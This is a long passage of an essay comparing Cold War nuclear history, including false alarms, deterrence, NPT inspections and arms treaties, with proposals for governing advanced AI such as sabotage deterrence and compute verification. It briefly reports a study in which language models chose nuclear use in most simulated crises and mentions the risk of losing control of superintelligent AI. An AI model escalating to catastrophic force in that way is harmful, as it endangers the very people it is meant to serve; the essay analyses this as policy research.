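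In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, his account to a 1997 conference, Arkhipov says the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it, dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired past them. A captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack, dived and fired back. History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* describes Savitsky panicking at this point and coming close to a launch. The National Security Archive takes Arkhipov's talk as implicit confirmation that the captain could have used the torpedo.

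These are recollections from 35 or 40 years later, and they differ on whether Savitsky gave an order or whether Arkhipov talked him out of it. But they leave little doubt that an exhausted captain with a nuclear weapon had to work out for himself whether a war had started, and that the safeguard that night was the judgement of a few officers.

The next day, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to take the American missiles out of Turkey. Because the second promise stayed secret for years, many Americans wrongly concluded that Khrushchev had simply given in to toughness. Historians still dispute how much American nuclear superiority contributed to his retreat. Six of Kennedy's senior advisers wrote in 1982 that American superiority in conventional forces around Cuba had been decisive. The crisis also helped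 bring about a direct line between Washington and Moscow and the first of the arms treaties.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

By the 1970s each side could destroy the other, but missiles in silos were still vulnerable, and an intercontinental missile takes only about thirty minutes to arrive. Both governments wanted the option of launching before the enemy's warheads landed. To use it, a president would have to act on a warning, possibly within a few minutes.

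On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, and at other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. The air force launched interceptors and an airborne command post, which took off without the president. After about six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, American officials ruled out retaliation because satellites had found no missiles. The group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had put a training tape into a live computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system, which may be the same mistake described differently.

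Many accounts of the 9 November false alarm include a call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that probably came during a different alarm. In an account by the former CIA director Robert Gates, reprinted by the National Security Archive (2012), an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. The number then rose to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned that it was a false alarm, according to IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). The 9 November alarm came in mid-morning. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits much better because a faulty computer chip set off another false alarm in the middle of that night.

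In each case the second set of sensors showed no attack. It also helped that there was no crisis under way, so a surprise attack seemed unlikely. After the November alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

The United States and the Soviet Union had much less goodwill toward each other in September 1983. A Soviet fighter had just shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. On 26 September Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on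 high clouds for rocket exhaust.

Petrov's report mattered because it spared his superiors from having to judge the warning in a few minutes. People often credit him with saving the world, but Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single officer could have started or prevented a war, because the Soviet system required confirmation from several sources. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, but Petrov's superiors probably would have looked for other evidence.

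In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that ended with simulated nuclear strikes. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) published declassified documents on the episode. The Soviet Union put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert, and Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Germany, advised against responding in kind. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". But the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, using archives from the former Eastern bloc, that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was coming.

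Militaries now use AI to help interpret the kind of data that Petrov had to judge. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was integral to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). But an American defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for launch decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would let AI make that decision anyway. It therefore gives little weight to a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. It argues that the greater dangers are bad information and AI-guided hypersonic weapons,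 which could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Nuclear powers have no agreed definition of a human in the loop, and an officer who only approves what a computer recommends might satisfy a weak one.

### Deterrence, taboo or luck

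Deterrence explains well how Kennedy and Khrushchev behaved once they saw the danger. Kennedy had a huge advantage in warheads but still would not bet that every Soviet bomb would miss. Deterrence explains less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea in the early 1950s, when the Soviet Union had few ways of hitting American cities, or in Vietnam, against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons.

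Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) attributes much of this restraint to a growing belief that using nuclear weapons was unacceptable. Some of her best evidence comes from people who disliked the taboo. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained that it was an obstacle and wanted to get rid of it. The taboo may be weaker among the public. In a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, about 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

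Neither deterrence nor the taboo explains why the false alarms didn't lead to nuclear war. Nobody in those episodes wanted one, and the danger came from warning systems that existed because of deterrence. Dean Acheson, who advised Kennedy in 1962, attributed the outcome in Cuba to "plain dumb luck". That is a fair description of what happened on B-59, but it overstates the role of luck in the whole crisis, which both leaders worked hard to end. The 1979 alarm is weaker evidence for luck, because officers checked the warning against other sensors. They might have trusted those sensors less during a crisis like Cuba.

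### What 77 years without a nuclear war can prove

A long run without war is compatible with a yearly risk of 1%, but it counts against higher risks. To see how strongly, we can assume the chance of nuclear war has been the same, $p$, in each of the 77 years since the first Soviet test. The chance of no war is then $(1-p)^{77}$. We start by treating three possible values of $p$ as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of no war under that value, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

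| Yearly risk of war | Chance of no war in 77 years | Belief at the start | Belief after 77 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| 1% | 46% | 33% | 31% |
| 3% | 10% | 33% | 6% |

The record counts heavily against a yearly risk of 3%. It does little to separate 0.1% from 1%, because survival is only twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. Averaged over the three possibilities, the estimated risk falls from about 1.4% a year to about 0.6%. On these numbers, the chance of nuclear war over the next 77 years is still 27%.

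It is also unrealistic to assume that the risk is constant, so quiet years are weak evidence about the next crisis. Kennedy later put the odds of war in October 1962 at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. If one in three was right, and the war would have gone nuclear, those two weeks carried about as much risk as forty years at 1% a year.

Another problem is that if a nuclear war killed everyone, no one would be left to count the years, so anyone who can count them will find an unbroken record. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this makes people underestimate the risk of such catastrophes, an effect they called the "anthropic shadow". Other philosophers reply that a prisoner who survives a firing squad should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. The reply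 is somewhat persuasive, and a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, so the calculation has some value, but it can't show that the risk was low. The details of the close calls are better evidence, and they are not very reassuring.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed a kind of deterrence for AI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They were worried about superintelligence, which they defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons its rivals could not resist, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They expected either risk to lead rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished.

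They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government might start with spying and covert sabotage of a rival's training runs. If that didn't work, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Knowing this, neither the United States nor China would bid for dominance. To reduce the chance of a mistake, governments would spell out the steps in advance, keep data centres away from cities and develop ways of inspecting each other's projects.

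The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens an attack before the rival has used its AI for anything, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains that MAIM's supporters can't wait and retaliate because a country that lost the race completely would have nothing left to retaliate with.

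Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept most of this. They say MAIM is closer to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and that critics shouldn't judge it by the conditions for nuclear retaliation. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the long nuclear peace lends MAIM very little support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) offers some closer precedents, including cyberattacks on Iran and North Korea and the wartime sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme. In those cases, though, the saboteur was either much stronger than its target or already at war with it. The United States and China are nuclear powers at peace. The American generals who wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it had a bomb never persuaded a president to try.

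A second objection is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest one line, an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on smarter-than-human AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line is too vague and would come too late. AI tools speed up research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when the line is crossed, and a very fast recursion could be over before rivals noticed.

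Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested it. Ambiguity seems to work when the forbidden act is rare and obviously hostile, but AI research goes on every day in companies that regard it as normal business. By July 2026, leading technologists were warning that they could be close to automating that research, according to Arms Control Today. A government would have to decide which part of this work justified risking a war.

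A government making the threat would also have to be able to detect its rival's work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and assume the worst, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud service. Analysts could just as easily miss a breakthrough in algorithms, which needs no new buildings. Many American officials were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost relatively little to develop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this uncertainty would exist in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives governments a reason to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat is supposed to bring about inspections, but a government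 needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Dispersing compute could make the threat of sabotage ineffective. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could rebuild data centres, put them underground or spread training over many sites. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a country that stops is about as badly off as one that is sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way, so it might as well carry on. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, where players act out a crisis between the two governments, sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither.

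Physical conditions currently favour sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the most advanced AI projects need data centres so large and hot that they are hard to hide or bury, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also say that delay would be useful in itself, and that a rival would have to spend heavily on protection. A reply to Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that, in the longer run, governments might agree to keep their compute concentrated so that it stays vulnerable. Such an agreement would be remarkable, although the superpowers eventually accepted a similar vulnerability for their cities.

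A mistake could lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotage was more dangerous than falling behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence, warns that better defences against spying and hacking could leave missiles as the only credible threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

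Several critics would rather reduce the fear that makes sabotage tempting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use superior AI to dominate them. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. MIRI instead wants earlier limits that are easier to monitor, such as limits on chip factories or large concentrations of compute.

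Governments therefore have contradictory advice about protecting their data centres. Mazarr would harden and disperse them so that no one could gain by striking first, as Wohlstetter wanted for bombers. Hendrycks and Khoja would avoid drastic hardening, because a rival could take it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr's advice makes sense if superintelligence arrives slowly and unevenly, as he expects, since no single moment would then justify an attack. But if one country could pull decisively ahead within months, protecting its data centres might frighten its rival into attacking.

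## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspection

The Cold War's close calls involved only two rival arsenals. Twenty nuclear powers would have made 190 pairs of possible enemies, and by the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent that. They had failed to agree on international ownership under the Baruch Plan, so they settled for a weaker system in which governments kept their own nuclear plants and international inspectors checked them. American consultants had unanimously rejected that kind of arrangement in 1946, but it has lasted for more than half a century, and many proposals for an international AI agency copy parts of it.

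### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to a new international agency, which would supply it to other countries for peaceful use. The proposal soon became known as Atoms for Peace. The historian Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks and to draw public attention away from the bomb.

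The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but never became a large supplier, because countries preferred to buy reactors and fuel directly from the United States, Canada or the Soviet Union. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov had warned the Americans in 1954 that reactors would spread the material for bombs, and he was right. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in return for a promise to use it peacefully, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

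France tested a nuclear bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union both worried about which country would be next, and the Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. The two superpowers drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons. Every other member promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, these countries kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised in Article VI to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. *Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams, 2026) treats this "grand bargain" as the basis of the whole nuclear order. The bargain was lopsided from the start, because inspectors could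 check the promise not to acquire weapons, while the promise to negotiate had no deadline. Members without weapons also gained some assurance that their neighbours weren't building any, which for many of them was probably more valuable than Article VI.

Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and North Korea has used that clause.

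### How inspectors account for uranium and plutonium

Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. A government tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has, where it is and how each plant is laid out, and inspectors check these declarations on site. For each plant, they periodically calculate the material unaccounted for:

$$\text{MUF} = B + I - O - E$$

where $B$ is the inventory at the start of the period, $I$ is what came in, $O$ is what went out, and $E$ is what inspectors find at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 550. If the inspectors find 541, then 9 kilograms are missing.

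The IAEA judges such a gap against a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material to make one bomb, allowing for normal losses. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that could go into a bomb quickly, inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month.

Bookkeeping works very well for sealed fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well for plutonium in solution or powder. If a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year and its operators measure that to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. More frequent measurements reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

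Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera records movements between visits. Together they preserve what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, so inspectors don't have to remeasure everything on each visit. If the cameras are off for long enough, inspectors have to rebuild their account of the material from records they may not trust.

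Safeguards on declared material don't help inspectors find a plant that the government never declared. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors who regularly visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, always found the declared material there in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

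In 1997 the IAEA's board responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 countries now apply. Governments that accept it also declare their uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and nuclear research. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust, because a few microscopic particles can reveal what a plant has enriched and to what level. Without the protocol, the agency can usually account for the material a country has declared, but it can't credibly assure others that nothing else exists.

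### South Africa and North Korea

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time, and nine do now. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and was thinking of how many countries would be able to build the weapons, so his figure is a poor estimate of how many would have built them without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the ability did spread, and most countries that acquired it did not build a bomb. By common counts, around thirty governments have explored building one, and ten have succeeded.

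The tenth was South Africa, which built six bombs and then took them apart. It joined the treaty in 1991 but didn't admit to having built the bombs until 1993. IAEA inspectors went through years of operating records from its enrichment plant to check that the amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have made, and they found no sign that any was missing. The treaty didn't cause the decision to disarm. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white government may not have wanted to leave bombs to its successor. Inspection gave South Africa a way to convince other countries that the bombs were gone.

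North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's chemical analysis pointed to several operations over a few years, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years and then collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

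The inspectors had caught North Korea through a very small discrepancy. But China and South Korea feared a war or a collapse on their borders, and no American president thought an attack was worth the risk to Seoul, so the other governments never found a penalty that would change North Korea's mind.

### Iran and the review conference of 2026

Iran has had a safeguards agreement since 1974. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz, and in 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which then imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear program and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, along with a rule that countries must hand over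 the design of a new plant as soon as they decide to build it.

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). No other treaty member without nuclear weapons has ever made uranium of that grade. The stockpile contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. This is consistent with an estimate, reported by NDTV, of up to ten bombs.

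On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

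The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and ended the inspections used to track the uranium. The agency had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms, but now it can't say where any of it is. In early 2026 it was relying on commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the stockpile.

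Several attempts to restart inspections have failed. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled them in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspectors to return. Since then, inspectors have visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

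On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. France, Germany, Britain and the United States said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the board had delayed this mandatory step for over a year to give Iran time to comply. Russia and China voted against, and because both can veto council action, Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged such action unlikely. Grossi asked the council for immediate access in October (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)), without success.

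Iran says inspections are impossible under the threat of more attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed sites*, a Reuters story published in the Jerusalem Post on 19 November, quotes an Iranian statement that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and could use what inspectors learn to choose targets. This worry is reasonable, even though Western governments call Iran's position stonewalling and Iran was obstructing inspectors long before anyone bombed it. A survey of Soviet uranium mines in 1946 would have raised the same problem.

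Iran might leave the treaty. In November, its members of parliament debated doing so, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The head of a parliamentary committee said on 23 November that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited the leadership's decision (RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026)).

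The war also dominated the treaty's review conference, which members hold about every five years. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks in New York, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, gave up without putting the eight-page final draft to the delegates. The American delegation insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Viet called a third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022, "disastrous for this regime".

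That is probably too strong. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also failed to agree on a substantive final text, and a failed conference changes nobody's obligations. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the last three conferences each broke down over a single regional dispute. Williams thinks Iran was only the apparent cause, and that members have argued for decades about when the nuclear powers should disarm. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, sees continuing splits over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, the main parts of the treaty's bargain. The treaty can survive bad conferences, but if Iran left and built a bomb, Saudi Arabia and others might well reconsider their membership.

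### How much of the restraint came from the treaty

Governments with no interest in a bomb were the most likely to join the treaty, so its many members' compliance proves little about its effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this by estimating each country's willingness to make such commitments from its record on other treaties. After this correction, members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than comparable non-members. This is decent evidence that the treaty had some effect, though no statistical correction can fully account for what a government privately wanted.

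Alliances explain some of the most important cases better than the treaty does. South Korea joined the treaty in 1975 while running a secret weapons programme, and it gave up a planned reprocessing plant after the United States threatened the alliance. Taiwan, also a member, abandoned its programme in 1988, when a senior nuclear official who had been informing the CIA defected and Washington demanded that Taiwan shut down a reactor. In both places American protection reduced the need for a bomb, and building one risked losing that protection. Williams warns that if the United States disarmed on its own, allies that rely on it might leave the treaty and build their own weapons.

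Nicholas Miller (2014) argued that the threat of sanctions has deterred countries from seeking nuclear weapons. Since the late 1970s American law has threatened to cut off aid to countries that seek bomb technology, and most of those with the most to lose never tried to get it. The remaining targets were countries with few ties to the United States, which sanctions were least likely to sway. Sanctions have a poor reputation because the best-known of these targets, North Korea and Iran, carried on.

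Cost influenced Sweden, where military leaders in the 1960s saw that a bomb would take money from their conventional forces. But cost can't explain why Japan and Germany have no bomb when Pakistan and North Korea do.

The treaty probably had most of its effect through these other causes. Inspectors gave the United States evidence to act on, and sanctions were easier to justify against a country that had violated the treaty. American pressure made the treaty much stronger, but that pressure would often have come too late without inspections.

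### Proposals for AI based on the treaty

OpenAI's leaders have proposed an IAEA for AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the agency as an example to follow, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). A body that closely resembled the IAEA would take declarations from governments about their data centres and large training runs, and send inspectors to check them. It would depend on other governments to punish those that cheated.

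Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) adapts Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace plan. In Hatz's summary, member countries would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits broadly, and jointly withhold essential inputs such as advanced chips from non-members. Atoms for Peace is a slightly awkward model because it spread reactors years before strong safeguards existed. An AI version could avoid that mistake by keeping the chips in inspected data centres and giving other countries access to models over the internet, though those countries would then depend on the hosts for continued access.

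Researchers at MIRI went further in November 2025 and published a full draft treaty. It would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations, well below what leading companies already use, and would require owners to register any cluster larger than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Unlike the NPT, its limits would apply to the leaders as well as everyone else.

Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that governments are ready for a broad agreement on AI. According to Hatz, they argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing have no comparable understanding about AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that any club of advanced states risks deepening the divide between members and outsiders, as critics say the nuclear treaty has.

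### Chips in place of uranium

All these schemes depend on counting something physical, usually compute. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few suppliers can withhold. It acknowledges that TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best chips with machines from one Dutch company, ASML, but argues that China will eventually catch up and that chips are being smuggled on a large scale in the meantime.

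The objection makes uranium sound scarcer than it is. Many countries have the ore, but few can enrich it, because enrichment, like chipmaking, requires precision manufacturing. Enrichment technology leaked too. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The leaks didn't ruin the system, because buyers still needed years to turn the parts into a bomb, which left time to detect the work. Black-market chips leave less time because they work as soon as someone plugs them in.

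Chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution, but counting them shows much less. Plutonium behind an intact seal is not in a bomb, whereas a chip can be used to train a forbidden model while it sits in its rack in front of a camera, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to detect prohibited training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that the snapshots came from a permitted run. As a rough illustration, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations needs about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days if each performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. If a country has a million declared chips and uses 29,000 of them for a secret run, inspectors who examine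 100 chips at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one used in that run.

This works only if nobody can tamper with the records and the secret run uses declared chips. An undeclared cluster would be like Iraq's hidden plant, except that chips give off no radiation or dust that could reveal it. A cluster of 29,000 chips would still be hard to hide because it would draw around 40 megawatts.

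Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA has been able to use the same significant quantities for decades. But the compute needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the work of the 29,000 chips would need only about 1,300 three years later. A cluster of that size would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Even if its owner had declared the chips, inspectors would have to sample about 2,300 to have the same 95% chance. An AI agency would need to keep lowering its thresholds, and each cut would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection.

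Models are also far easier to copy than bombs. Each new bomb needs its own fissile material, but a finished model is a file that a thief can take or a company can publish. Controlling compute can delay the first dangerous model and limit how many copies anyone runs at once, but it does little once the file is public. AI Frontiers adds that companies often have commercial reasons to make their models widely available.

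The fact that private companies lead AI development is less of an obstacle to international inspection than it looks. Companies own many of the world's nuclear plants, and under the treaty their governments are accountable to the IAEA for them. However, AI inspectors would be asking politically influential firms to show them trade secrets.

The breadth of AI's uses is a harder problem. Reactors and bombs are different devices, but the same AI model might help a chemist make a medicine or a poison. AI Frontiers therefore prefers sector-by-sector standards, like those of international civil aviation. Röhrlich replies to this kind of argument that nuclear technology never came with a clear line between peaceful and military uses either. Governments negotiated one, and most proliferation crises have been disputes about where it lay. Iran, for example, claims a right to enrich uranium, and the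 treaty sets no explicit limit on how highly it may be enriched.

She is right about the history, but the negotiators had the advantage of arguing about enrichment levels and kilograms, which inspectors can measure and which track fairly closely how near a country is to a bomb. The European Union has made a start for AI by presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk. Training computation can also be measured, but it is a much looser guide to danger than 60% enrichment.

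A close copy of the NPT would also fail to restrain the countries that matter most. The NPT kept bombs from spreading while the five nuclear powers went on building them, and the world's stockpile of warheads grew for another sixteen years after the treaty took effect. That gap may be tolerable if the main worry is that a terrorist group or a small dictatorship will get hold of a dangerous model. But to address the risk that American or Chinese companies will lose control of the most capable systems, an AI treaty would have to restrain the leading countries, and for nuclear weapons that took separate negotiations between Washington and Moscow.

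## Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, 1963 to 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not cap the American and Soviet arsenals, so Washington and Moscow had to negotiate limits between themselves. They signed about a dozen agreements from 1963 onward, and mostly limited only what each side could verify.

Inspections can also help an enemy choose targets, which was a problem for the Baruch Plan and is Iran's complaint today. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because rivals seldom find a way to verify compliance without exposing too much about their forces.

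### Tests, silos and satellites

After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to ban nuclear tests. Tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water are hard to hide because distant instruments can detect the debris, flash or sound. An underground test mostly produces a tremor, and in 1963 seismologists couldn't reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. They lowered their request from about twenty visits a year to seven, but Khrushchev suspected that the real purpose was spying and offered only two or three. In July 1963 the American, British and Soviet negotiators left out underground tests and agreed in ten days to ban the others.

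The resulting Limited Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place underground after the treaty.

Seismology has improved a lot since then. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that a worldwide network of sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Diplomats designed the network for a complete test ban, which they finished negotiating in 1996. But the US Senate rejected the ban in 1999, partly because very small tests might still escape detection, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The nuclear analysts Ankit Panda and James McKeon argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. The test ban is a good example, since it has never taken effect even though most of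 the technical objection of 1963 has gone.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. By then both countries had satellites that could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction. Moscow refused to admit inspectors because it feared espionage, so satellites and other remote sensors were the only agreed way to check compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

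Analysts can count silos in satellite images, but not the warheads on the missiles inside. The SALT interim agreement therefore froze the number of launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, and did not limit warheads. In the first half of the 1970s the United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three. That added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union soon did the same with bigger missiles.

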